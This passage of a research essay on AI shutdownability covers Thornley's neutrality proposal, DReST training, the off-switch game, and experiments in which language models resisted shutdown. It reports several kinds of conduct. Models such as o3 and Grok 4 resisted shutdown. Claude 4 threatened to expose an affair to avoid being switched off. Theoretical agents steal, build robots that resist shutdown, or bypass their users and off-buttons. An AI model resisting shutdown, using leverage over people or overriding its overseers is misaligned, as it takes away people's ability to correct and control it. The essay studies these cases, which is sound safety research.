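- *The Ramsey Yardstick*: a utility gain at one length equals a gain at another if and only if the agent is indifferent between getting one gain or the other when the two lengths are equally likely. This puts the separate utility functions on a common scale.
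- *Transitivity*.
- *A weak independence condition*: if X and Y give the lengths the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is indifferent after mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

To illustrate the proof, suppose X gives the fact-finder 5 facts if the trajectory is short and 22 if it is long, while Y gives 8 and 16. If each fact is worth one unit of utility at either length, X totals 27 and Y totals 24, so the agent should choose X, even though X is worse when the trajectory is short.

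1. Let Z be a lottery with equal chances of 5 facts in a short trajectory and 21 in a long one. X does as well as Z at the short length and better at the long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to Z, whatever chances X gives the two lengths.
2. Move four facts in Z from the long trajectory to the short one, which leaves 9 and 17. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between Z and this new lottery.
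3. The new lottery beats Y at both lengths, 9 to 8 and 17 to 16. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to Y.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

The weak independence condition lets the second step work when there are more than two lengths.

Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at each moment. That person would still save and plan, but wouldn't try to live longer. The agent doesn't need this false belief, because it can know that it could delay its shutdown and still give that fact no weight.

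Designers also choose the common scale. If they want the agent to plan as though early shutdown is unlikely, they can train it to give a fact less weight in a short trajectory than in a long one. Thornley considers this an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs, which plan as if shutdown will never happen. But these weights don't change when the agent learns more about when it will be shut down, so an agent trained to treat early shutdown as unlikely will keep investing for the long term even after people announce that they will probably switch it off tomorrow.

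### Bad bets on its own shutdown

Neutrality closely resembles Audere's weak indifference condition, with the length of the trajectory as the event. So by Audere's theorem, a neutral agent must either have circular preferences or bet badly when its choice doesn't affect the odds. The four bets from the war story show how this happens if, as before, "Northland wins" stands for "nobody presses the button" and both outcomes have equal weight.

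| Action | Chance of no press | U without a press | U with a press | Score at equal weights | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent ranks SS above NS and NN above SN, so it won't pay the courier's fee to change the chance of a press. But the two actions it ranks highest are the worst two on average, and it gives up 0.7 by choosing either. Changing the weights doesn't help, because NN always scores 0.1 more than SN and SS always scores 0.1 more than NS, so one of the two bad bets always ranks first. With equal weights, the agent ranks the actions the same way as a causally indifferent agent that values the bet equally under its task and shutdown functions.

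Thornley discusses a case in which this matters outside of betting. An agent can earn $1 for its user honestly or steal $2. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down at the next step if it works honestly, and a 99% chance if it steals. If they don't shut it down, it earns another $100. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. But stealing yields $1 more than working both if shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) and if it doesn't ($102 rather than $101), so a neutral agent steals.

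He accepts this as a disadvantage of Neutrality but makes three points in its defence. Any agent that doesn't fully share people's goals will sometimes do things they dislike. This agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about the law, so that it values stealing at 0 instead of 2 and chooses to work. Developers would need to get POST right the first time, but could then correct the agent's other goals by trial and error.

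That answer works well for a theft of $2 but less well for harm that people can't undo, because the prospect of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent. An ordinary agent with bad goals might behave well to avoid being switched off, whereas a neutral one would misbehave as soon as doing so served its goals. People would probably discover those goals sooner, but possibly through a serious accident.

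### When a neutral agent may still interfere

The argument that neutral agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting leaves the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley examines several situations in which this assumption fails.

The simplest way such an agent could still prevent its shutdown is by accident. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. It would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut down the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

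An agent might also treat survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose it thinks that if it resists shutdown and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the next step. Resisting then looks better among the longer trajectories, even though it has an immediate drawback. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt, which in his example lowers the chance of early shutdown by only 0.0001.

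The agent may also manage the news, like the agent in the 2015 example that built an arm to press its shutdown button if a coin landed tails. Suppose a fair coin determines how well an agent's work will go. After bad news, it will finish a long run with $2. After good news, it could finish a long run with $5, but there is an 80% chance that people will stop it early with $2. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after good news, which would cut the chance of an early stop to 20%.

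The agent's payoff in a short run is $2 with or without the robot. Its average payoff in a long run is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9, or about $3.33, with it. The agent therefore builds the robot, which raises the average because a larger share of the long runs pay $5.

Thornley thinks this danger is limited because the agent has to commit itself in advance. Once the coin has landed, resisting would only lose it money at each length, so it allows shutdown. Committing also takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the totals are $4.50 without it and about $3.33 with it, and any cost above about 42 cents would deter the agent. A neutral agent would also choose the cheapest way to build the robot, which is unlikely to include hiding it. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the problem to be rare, but they return to deterrence by cost, since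 the agent does gain from resisting here and people must make resistance expensive enough to deter it.

POST also leaves a gap around subagents. One reply in a discussion of the training experiments concedes that POST doesn't guarantee an agent won't build them, and that an agent would do so if it looked good at every trajectory length. Thornley points out that the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would be neutral too. That may be true of language models, but it doesn't help with subagents that aren't copies, such as the crane software on the building site.

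A neutral robot's behavior also depends on how shutdown is defined. If it ignored every threat to its existence, it would walk into traffic, so Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. Being hit by a car then doesn't shorten the trajectory, and the robot will take trouble to avoid it. By the same reasoning, though, it would take trouble to stop people from shutting it down in any other way, such as cutting its power if the signal failed.

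### Whether incomplete preferences would survive

A long-standing objection is that preferential gaps leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose the fact-finder is due to finish a short trajectory with 9 facts. Somebody offers to swap this for a long trajectory with 20, and the agent accepts because it has no preference between the two. They then offer a short trajectory with 8 facts in exchange for the long one, and it accepts again. It ends up with 8 facts when it could have kept 9. Philosophers call this kind of series of trades a money pump. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that advanced agents would notice this weakness and remove it by completing their preferences. If a POST agent did so, the Second Theorem could again apply to it.

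Thornley replies that gaps permit the bad trades but don't compel the agent to make them. The agent can follow a policy of never accepting an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up 9 facts in a short trajectory, it would refuse 8 facts in a short trajectory and keep the long one. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it wouldn't enter a series of trades in which every remaining option was worse than something it had passed up. Sami Petersen later formalized a choice rule of this kind to show that an agent's preferences could stay incomplete without making it vulnerable.

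Some philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, consider it irrational to let past options affect present choices. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

Under this policy, an agent that has passed up the 9 facts reliably chooses the long trajectory over the short one with 8, so it then behaves as if it preferred to keep running. The best reply to this objection is that the situation shouldn't arise after training. If competent agents choose only between same-length lotteries, Neutrality+ gives them complete preferences over all the options they face, and the gaps in their preferences affect their choices only during training.

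This moves the dispute to another axiom, Independence, which neutral agents violate. Independence says that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and some third lottery to the same mixture with Y. The example of the coin and the robot shows the violation. Before the toss, the agent wants to resist if it gets good news, but once it gets good news, it no longer wants to. Gustafsson also has a money pump against agents that violate Independence. An agent that tried to make itself consistent might change its preferences so that it would carry out its earlier plan and resist. Thornley grants that this is a concern, but he expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive for an agent to make, and easy for people to notice.

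Ordinary training might also never produce gaps in an agent's preferences. Developers often train agents in environments where the agent always knows what state it is in. In such environments, at least one best policy involves no randomness, so a fully trained agent may pick the same trajectory every time. Its preferences are then complete by Thornley's behavioural definition. He proposes hiding some information from the agent during training.

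### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this purpose, which they call DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row, and its reward in round i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The fraction c/m is the agent's score divided by the best possible score for the trajectory length it chose. There are k available lengths, and n is how often the agent has already chosen this one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks when the agent has chosen a length more often than it would under an even split.

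Suppose λ is 0.9 and, in the first four rounds, the agent has chosen the long trajectory three times and the short one once. In the fifth round, a perfect score earns 0.9 for a long trajectory and 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

Two scores measure the trained agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of trajectory length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the average share the agent collects of the reward available at the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents trained this way learned to be both neutral and useful in small grids.

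Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new environments. They trained neural networks to collect coins in grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. They compared DReST with a default reward based only on the coins collected, using two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. After 100 million steps, the agents scored as follows in grids that they had not seen before:

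| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

These agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, as would an agent that chose one length 79% of the time, so they are some way from an even split. The researchers were surprised that they were more useful than the default agents. The default agents did better in the training grids but worse in new ones, and the researchers suspect that random choices keep an agent from overfitting to its training grids.

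They also trained language models. After finding that the order of the options had affected some of their earlier results, they reran these experiments with larger models and randomised orders. The October 2026 revision of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four models, each trained on 2,048 prompts. In one prompt, the model analyses a dataset for an economist. It can stop after 50,000 steps with work that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with work that scores 9 or 7. DReST rewards it for choosing randomly between the 5 and the 9. On new kinds of task, the trained models had neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after default training, and usefulness scores of at least 0.99. (Because the test used only eight answers per prompt, even a perfectly random chooser would have scored about 0.90.)

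These prompts test POST, but the argument for safety depends on Neutrality. A further test therefore offered the models lotteries. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 35% chance of running for longer. It can raise this to 75% by writing a script, but its work will then score 1 instead of 3 if it stops early and 7 instead of 9 if it doesn't. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would never write the script. The models had seen nothing like this in training. The table gives the percentage of answers in which they chose to influence their shutdown, including a second test in which doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points:

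| Model | Main test, default | Main test, DReST | Small gain, default | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate for every model. On the second test, the rates for Qwen and Granite fell below 50%, which more random answering alone would not explain, since it would pull the rates towards 50%. The trained models also answered control questions sensibly, influencing their shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work, and in at most 8% when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length.

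Still, a neutral agent would score 0% in every column, and on the main test all four models influenced their shutdown in about two thirds of answers or more. This is a problem for the theory as well as the training, because Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy the condition about costly shifts without special training. An agent that chose lengths at random should therefore have refused to give anything up to change the odds of each length. These models learned to choose lengths fairly randomly, but mostly gave something up anyway. More capable agents may satisfy the condition on their own, or developers may have to train for Neutrality directly. The models were also only answering questions about imagined shutdowns, and their answers may not predict how they would treat a real one.

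### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform much worse. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible trajectory length and ignores its ability to get a longer one.

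His example is a grid in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A standard agent learns to press the button if doing so lets it collect more coins. A DReST agent presses it about half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. If a short run is worth 1 coin and a long one 100, the standard agent collects 100, while an agent that presses the button exactly half the time averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares each run only with others of the same length.

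*Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that expected score would better match what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised expected score in these grids would always choose the longer run, which violates POST. The reported gains of 11% and 17% in usefulness rely on a different measure, so they don't answer Thorstad's objection.

Thornley considers an argument like the one about taxes, taken from the philosopher James Joyce. A stranger offers to protect your parked car for $10. You might reason that you shouldn't pay, because you would rather have kept the money whether or not your windscreen gets smashed. But you should pay, because paying makes the damage less likely. Thornley says this reasoning goes wrong only because you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. A POST agent has no matching preference for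 a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This reply seems right, but it defends the agent's consistency, whereas Thorstad's complaint is about what its users lose.

Neutrality can still cause a loss even if agents in the real world face lotteries and so won't choose lengths at random. In Thorstad's grid, a neutral agent that had to give up even part of a coin to reach the button would never press it, and would usually collect less than the agent that presses it half the time. The loss is easiest to accept when people can decide how long the agent runs, because they can leave it on if a longer run is worth 100 coins. Making up for the loss is harder when the agent's own conduct determines whether it keeps running, as in the choice between working and stealing.

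The size of the loss in practice has to be found by experiment. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents for Neutrality itself and measure how well they do without adjusting for the length of the run.

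## Agents that defer when asked to shut down

Thorstad doubts that designers need to accept the performance loss that comes with neutrality. He argues that theorems like Thornley's describe agents that nobody has asked to stop, and that a request would change what many agents believe or want. If he is right, a patient agent with complete preferences and an ordinary utility function could still be safe to switch off, provided it cares somewhat about people and takes their requests seriously.

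### The off-switch game

The main formal result in favour of this escape is older than Thornley's theorems. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three options:

- *Act* without consulting the human, for example by disabling its off-switch first. This yields U.
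- *Switch itself off*. This yields 0.
- *Wait*: propose the action and let the human decide. This yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if the human switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. By Theorem 1, waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because waiting avoids the harm of acting when U is negative and keeps the benefit that switching off would lose when U is positive.

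In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's in which a digital assistant is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, the user has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking gains 8 because it avoids the 40% of cases in which the booking would be worth −20 on average.

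This assistant has a reason to keep its switch working, whereas utility indifference only removes an agent's reason to disable it. The assistant has that reason because the human's decision depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether the assistant stopped, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which can't beat the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to the indifference results of 2015.

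### How sure the agent is, and how reliable people are

The incentive to wait shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. An agent that knows U exactly gains nothing by asking, and it loses if the human might choose wrongly. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human sometimes errs and the AI has no uncertainty, waiting is never the AI's best option.

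Most real cases fall between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their Theorem 2 gives the gain from waiting as

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of a correction)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow the action for each extra unit of U. A correction happens when the human overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were unrelated to U.

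Neth uses a simpler kind of error, in which the user's answer is sometimes the opposite of what they want. The assistant might mishear, or the user might lie or be mistaken about their own wishes. The table applies this to both versions of the hotel example:

| Range of possible values | Booking at once | Asking, with no errors | Highest error rate at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
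| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The confident assistant stops asking once it expects more than about one in eighty of the user's answers to be wrong. It would still listen to the user's opinion, because information can't hurt it if it remains free to decide. But deferring means accepting the answer, and the assistant expects to do worse that way than by deciding for itself.

The main results also require that asking barely reduces the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites a proof of this by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave. In the hotel example, the first assistant stops asking if a question reduces the payoff by more than 8, and the second stops if it reduces the payoff by more than 0.5.

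Designers could make the agent less confident, but an agent with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies will do less good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this loss becomes steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from. As with impatient agents, the change that makes the agent safer also makes it less useful.

The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer to people even though they can't write down exactly what they value. Neth's more damaging conclusion is that once people can give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about their values, and those beliefs are probably as hard to specify as the values themselves. An agent confident that people would accept a permanently orange sky to stop climate change may turn the sky orange without asking, although people would want to be consulted on such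 a decision.

Some agents don't value the information. Theorem 1 resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never leaves an agent foreseeably worse off. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's rules allow, may refuse free evidence because it might be misleading. Correct updating is also too demanding for any real computer to guarantee. Neth shows that uncertainty about updating can lead to refusals in some situations, but not that such situations are common. Misleading answers seem the bigger problem in practice, because people often give them.

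### Errors outside the agent's uncertainty

Soares and colleagues had objected to relying on uncertainty about goals a year before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an agent programmed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers assume they can correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The agent is certain that satisfaction is the goal and uncertain only about how to produce it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants are more satisfying, but it would still resist being turned off, because that would end the drugging.

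Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of a similar case. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it calculates that action's value as either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1.

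The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, so even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Letting the human order a shutdown after the risky action has begun doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty system expects 2 or 54 from continuing. More evidence about the human's wishes doesn't help either, because the error is in the formula that turns those wishes into rewards.

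Carey then adds a mechanism that forces the system to shut down on command, so the human can advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the system ignores the advice. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will bypass the point at which the button works if it can, and the average then becomes negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the working system shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference succeeds if bypassing the button slightly lowers the system's reward and fails if bypassing it slightly raises that reward.

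The theorem assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about U, so it doesn't cover Carey's system. Carey concedes that it would apply if the programmers had made no mistakes, but people want a shutdown button largely because programmers might make mistakes. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that the rest of the system has some reason to keep.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify another gap. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

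Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an agent of this kind shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The agent must control whether it shuts down, and the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. The agent must also know what the human values and everything the human has observed, which would leave it with little need for the request.

### When the agent knows things people don't

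The original game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

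| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user can rely only on the version number. They refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best plan therefore has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational user half the time.

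If the assistant could report the type of code, the user would run it only in the two cases worth 3 and 5. The assistant would always wait, and the average would rise to 2. In general, Andrew Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human more, but not all, of that information, or letting the assistant send a limited message, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

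The assistant that bypasses its user is doing what is best for both of them, so this isn't a disaster in itself. The danger is that people can't distinguish this assistant from one that bypasses them because its goals are wrong. People want an off-switch for the assistant with wrong goals, but the model excludes that case by giving both players the same payoffs.

### What a request changes

Thorstad relies on the off-switch game for only part of his argument. He begins with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it picked up on a walk than drop it, but drops it when asked. Its preference given a request differs from its preference without one. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem describes agents nobody has asked to stop, because the theorem uses only an agent's preferences between continuing and shutting down.

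To represent the difference, he adds an earlier step to Thornley's shutdown-influencing state:

1. A human either requests a shutdown or doesn't.
2. The agent updates its beliefs.
3. The agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause, as before.
4. The button is either pressed or left alone, with chances that depend on the agent's choice.

One way a request can affect the agent's choice is by changing its beliefs, because people who urgently want it to stop may have noticed a danger. Suppose the fact-finder gets 8 facts if it shuts down and 20 if it continues safely, and it considers a disaster as bad as losing 600 facts. If it thinks a disaster has a 0.1% chance, continuing is worth 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 600 ≈ 19.4. If a request raises that chance to 5%, continuing is worth −11, so the agent prefers to shut down.

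This agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions. His First Theorem implies that it will now reliably choose Cause, which violates his second requirement but none of Thorstad's. The argument assumes that the agent minds the disaster. An agent that cares only about facts learns the same thing from the request but keeps working, unless the disaster would also interrupt its work.

A request can also matter in itself. Once the agent's history includes a request, an agent that respects what people want will prefer obeying it to defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same. The agent therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the condition that an agent doesn't care whether it has tried to influence whether the button is pressed. It can satisfy the other five conditions, and it needs to violate this one only after a request.

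Thornley would probably reply that such respect is another trained aversion, which may be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train an aversion to tampering with buttons only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. He says an agent's failure to always do what people want doesn't show that it is so indifferent to them, and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him.

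### The time before the request

One of Thorstad's own requirements is that an agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests. But his enriched tree starts with the request, so it leaves out anything the agent might do beforehand to avoid being asked. Whether an agent would try to avoid the request depends on which of the two effects makes it stop.

Suppose people would ask the fact-finder to stop in 2% of cases, including all the dangerous ones. A request then raises the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 5%, as above. The agent can leave itself open to requests or make itself unreachable. These figures are an illustration, not Thorstad's:

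| Why the agent stops when asked | Value if people can reach it | Value if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| It learns of a danger that it wants to avoid | 19.76 | 19.38 |
| It dislikes defying requests but doesn't mind the disaster | 19.76 | 20 |

Both agents shut down when asked, but the first wants people to be able to reach it, while the second would rather not receive the request. The first agent's deference depends on the assumptions of the off-switch game, though, and it may ignore requests once it is confident that people are making them by mistake. An agent with a broader respect for human wishes would know that people don't want it to avoid their requests, and it might stay reachable for that reason. Thorstad's argument depends on agents having this broader respect, not just a habit of obeying commands.

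*The Veto Variable* describes the agents for which neither effect works. These agents treat their goal as settled, don't need human approval to achieve it, and see no benefit in being corrected, whether for a mistaken goal or for poor execution. They therefore see any chance of human intervention only as a risk to the goal.

Thorstad and Thornley are also partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorems make catastrophe likely, and he is right that they don't without a premise about what agents value. Thornley wants a design that remains safe even if developers fail to give an agent good values, so he can't rely on the agent's respect for people. The request argument weakens the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown, but it doesn't protect against agents that lack good values.

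### Whether training produces such agents

Training could supply the missing premise if it tended to produce agents that avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that it does, under some simplifying assumptions. They start from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

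Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new state from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down and get the off state's reward once, or it can keep going. Some of the states ahead are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can follow a plan that is certain to keep bringing it back to them.

The proof swaps two rewards. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 10 for the off state and 4 for a recurrent state that the agent can reach in one step and then stay in forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying there forever counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits.

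| Goal | Shutting down | Staying in the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| With the two rewards swapped | 4 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

If the agent has no better option, it shuts down under the original goal but not after the swap. The swap always has this effect when the discounted number of visits is more than 1, which requires the agent to be patient enough. The swap changes rewards only in states that training never reached, so the new goal is as compatible with training as the original one.

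If n recurrent states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that don't, and no two goals share a swapped version. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which means at least half with one such state and at least 90% with nine. To turn these shares into probabilities, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. They also assume that rewards are never negative, which matters because an agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to stop.

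Thorstad mainly objects to the equal probabilities. They imply that even an agent that had learned not to steal would be at least as likely to take the albino snake in his example as to walk away. Each further option, such as using the snake to scare children, would make walking away less likely. Trained networks don't behave like this, because they learn general features and apply them to new cases.

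In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds that the known cases of agents learning the wrong goal are mild and often involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and its answer explained why that would be a mistake. This shows the model understood the goal, but a model's answer about an imagined case is weak evidence of what it would do after long training for high scores.

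The objection to equal probabilities seems right, and without them the theorem gives no estimate of how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. But this doesn't show that agents will generalise the way Thorstad hopes. An agent trained only to finish tasks may well learn to finish them in general, and keep going when someone asks it to stop halfway. Thorstad himself supports including shutdown requests in training.

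### Experiments on language models

Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems bears on the request argument. In the original version, a warning announced the shutdown, but nobody asked the models to accept it. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, usually resisted. Asking them to comply nearly eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5, as Thorstad would predict.

Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown fell only from 72% to 67% when the researchers made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

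Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the models. They ran a similar experiment with three 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When they told the models that shutdown took priority and explained how to carry it out, all three complied every time, even after learning that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

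These results count against a general drive to survive, but the coffee argument doesn't assume one. It predicts that an agent will resist shutdown when it would interrupt a task but not once the task is done, which is roughly what happened. The results also don't show that an agent with a firm goal will give it up on request. The researchers supplied both the task and the rule about shutdown as instructions, so a model that stopped may have been following the more important instruction.

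Thorstad also describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025. Its model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had asked the model to shut down, so the case fits Thorstad's distinction. But it also shows why the time before a request matters, since a model that learns of a planned shutdown can try to prevent it.

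Tests by Biyani and colleagues gave mixed results for models from 2026. In most of the developer sessions where a model failed to stop, it had confirmed that the request was genuine. These models had the request that Thorstad's argument calls for, but still prioritized their work over stopping.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the equal-probability assumption by training agents without shutdown requests, then putting them in an unfamiliar environment and increasing the number of places they can go. If Krakovna and Kramar's model is roughly right, agents should shut down less often as that number grows. If Thorstad is right, the number should make little difference, and what the agents learned about similar requests should matter much more.

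A second experiment could separate the two effects of a request. Researchers could tell an agent that they had chosen the time of the request at random, as in a fire drill, so that it gave no evidence of danger. An agent that stops only because it learns something would keep working, while one that respects requests would stop. Researchers could also vary how confident the agent is in its plan. In the off-switch game, deference fades as confidence grows, which would be a bad sign for more capable agents, but respect for requests need not fade.

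Researchers could test whether agents avoid being asked to shut down by giving them an easy, harmless-looking way to miss the message before it arrives. Thorstad's position would be much stronger if agents whose goals came from long training rather than a prompt left the channel open and stopped when the message came. Frequent evasion would support Thornley's view that developers need a safeguard that doesn't depend on an agent's good will.
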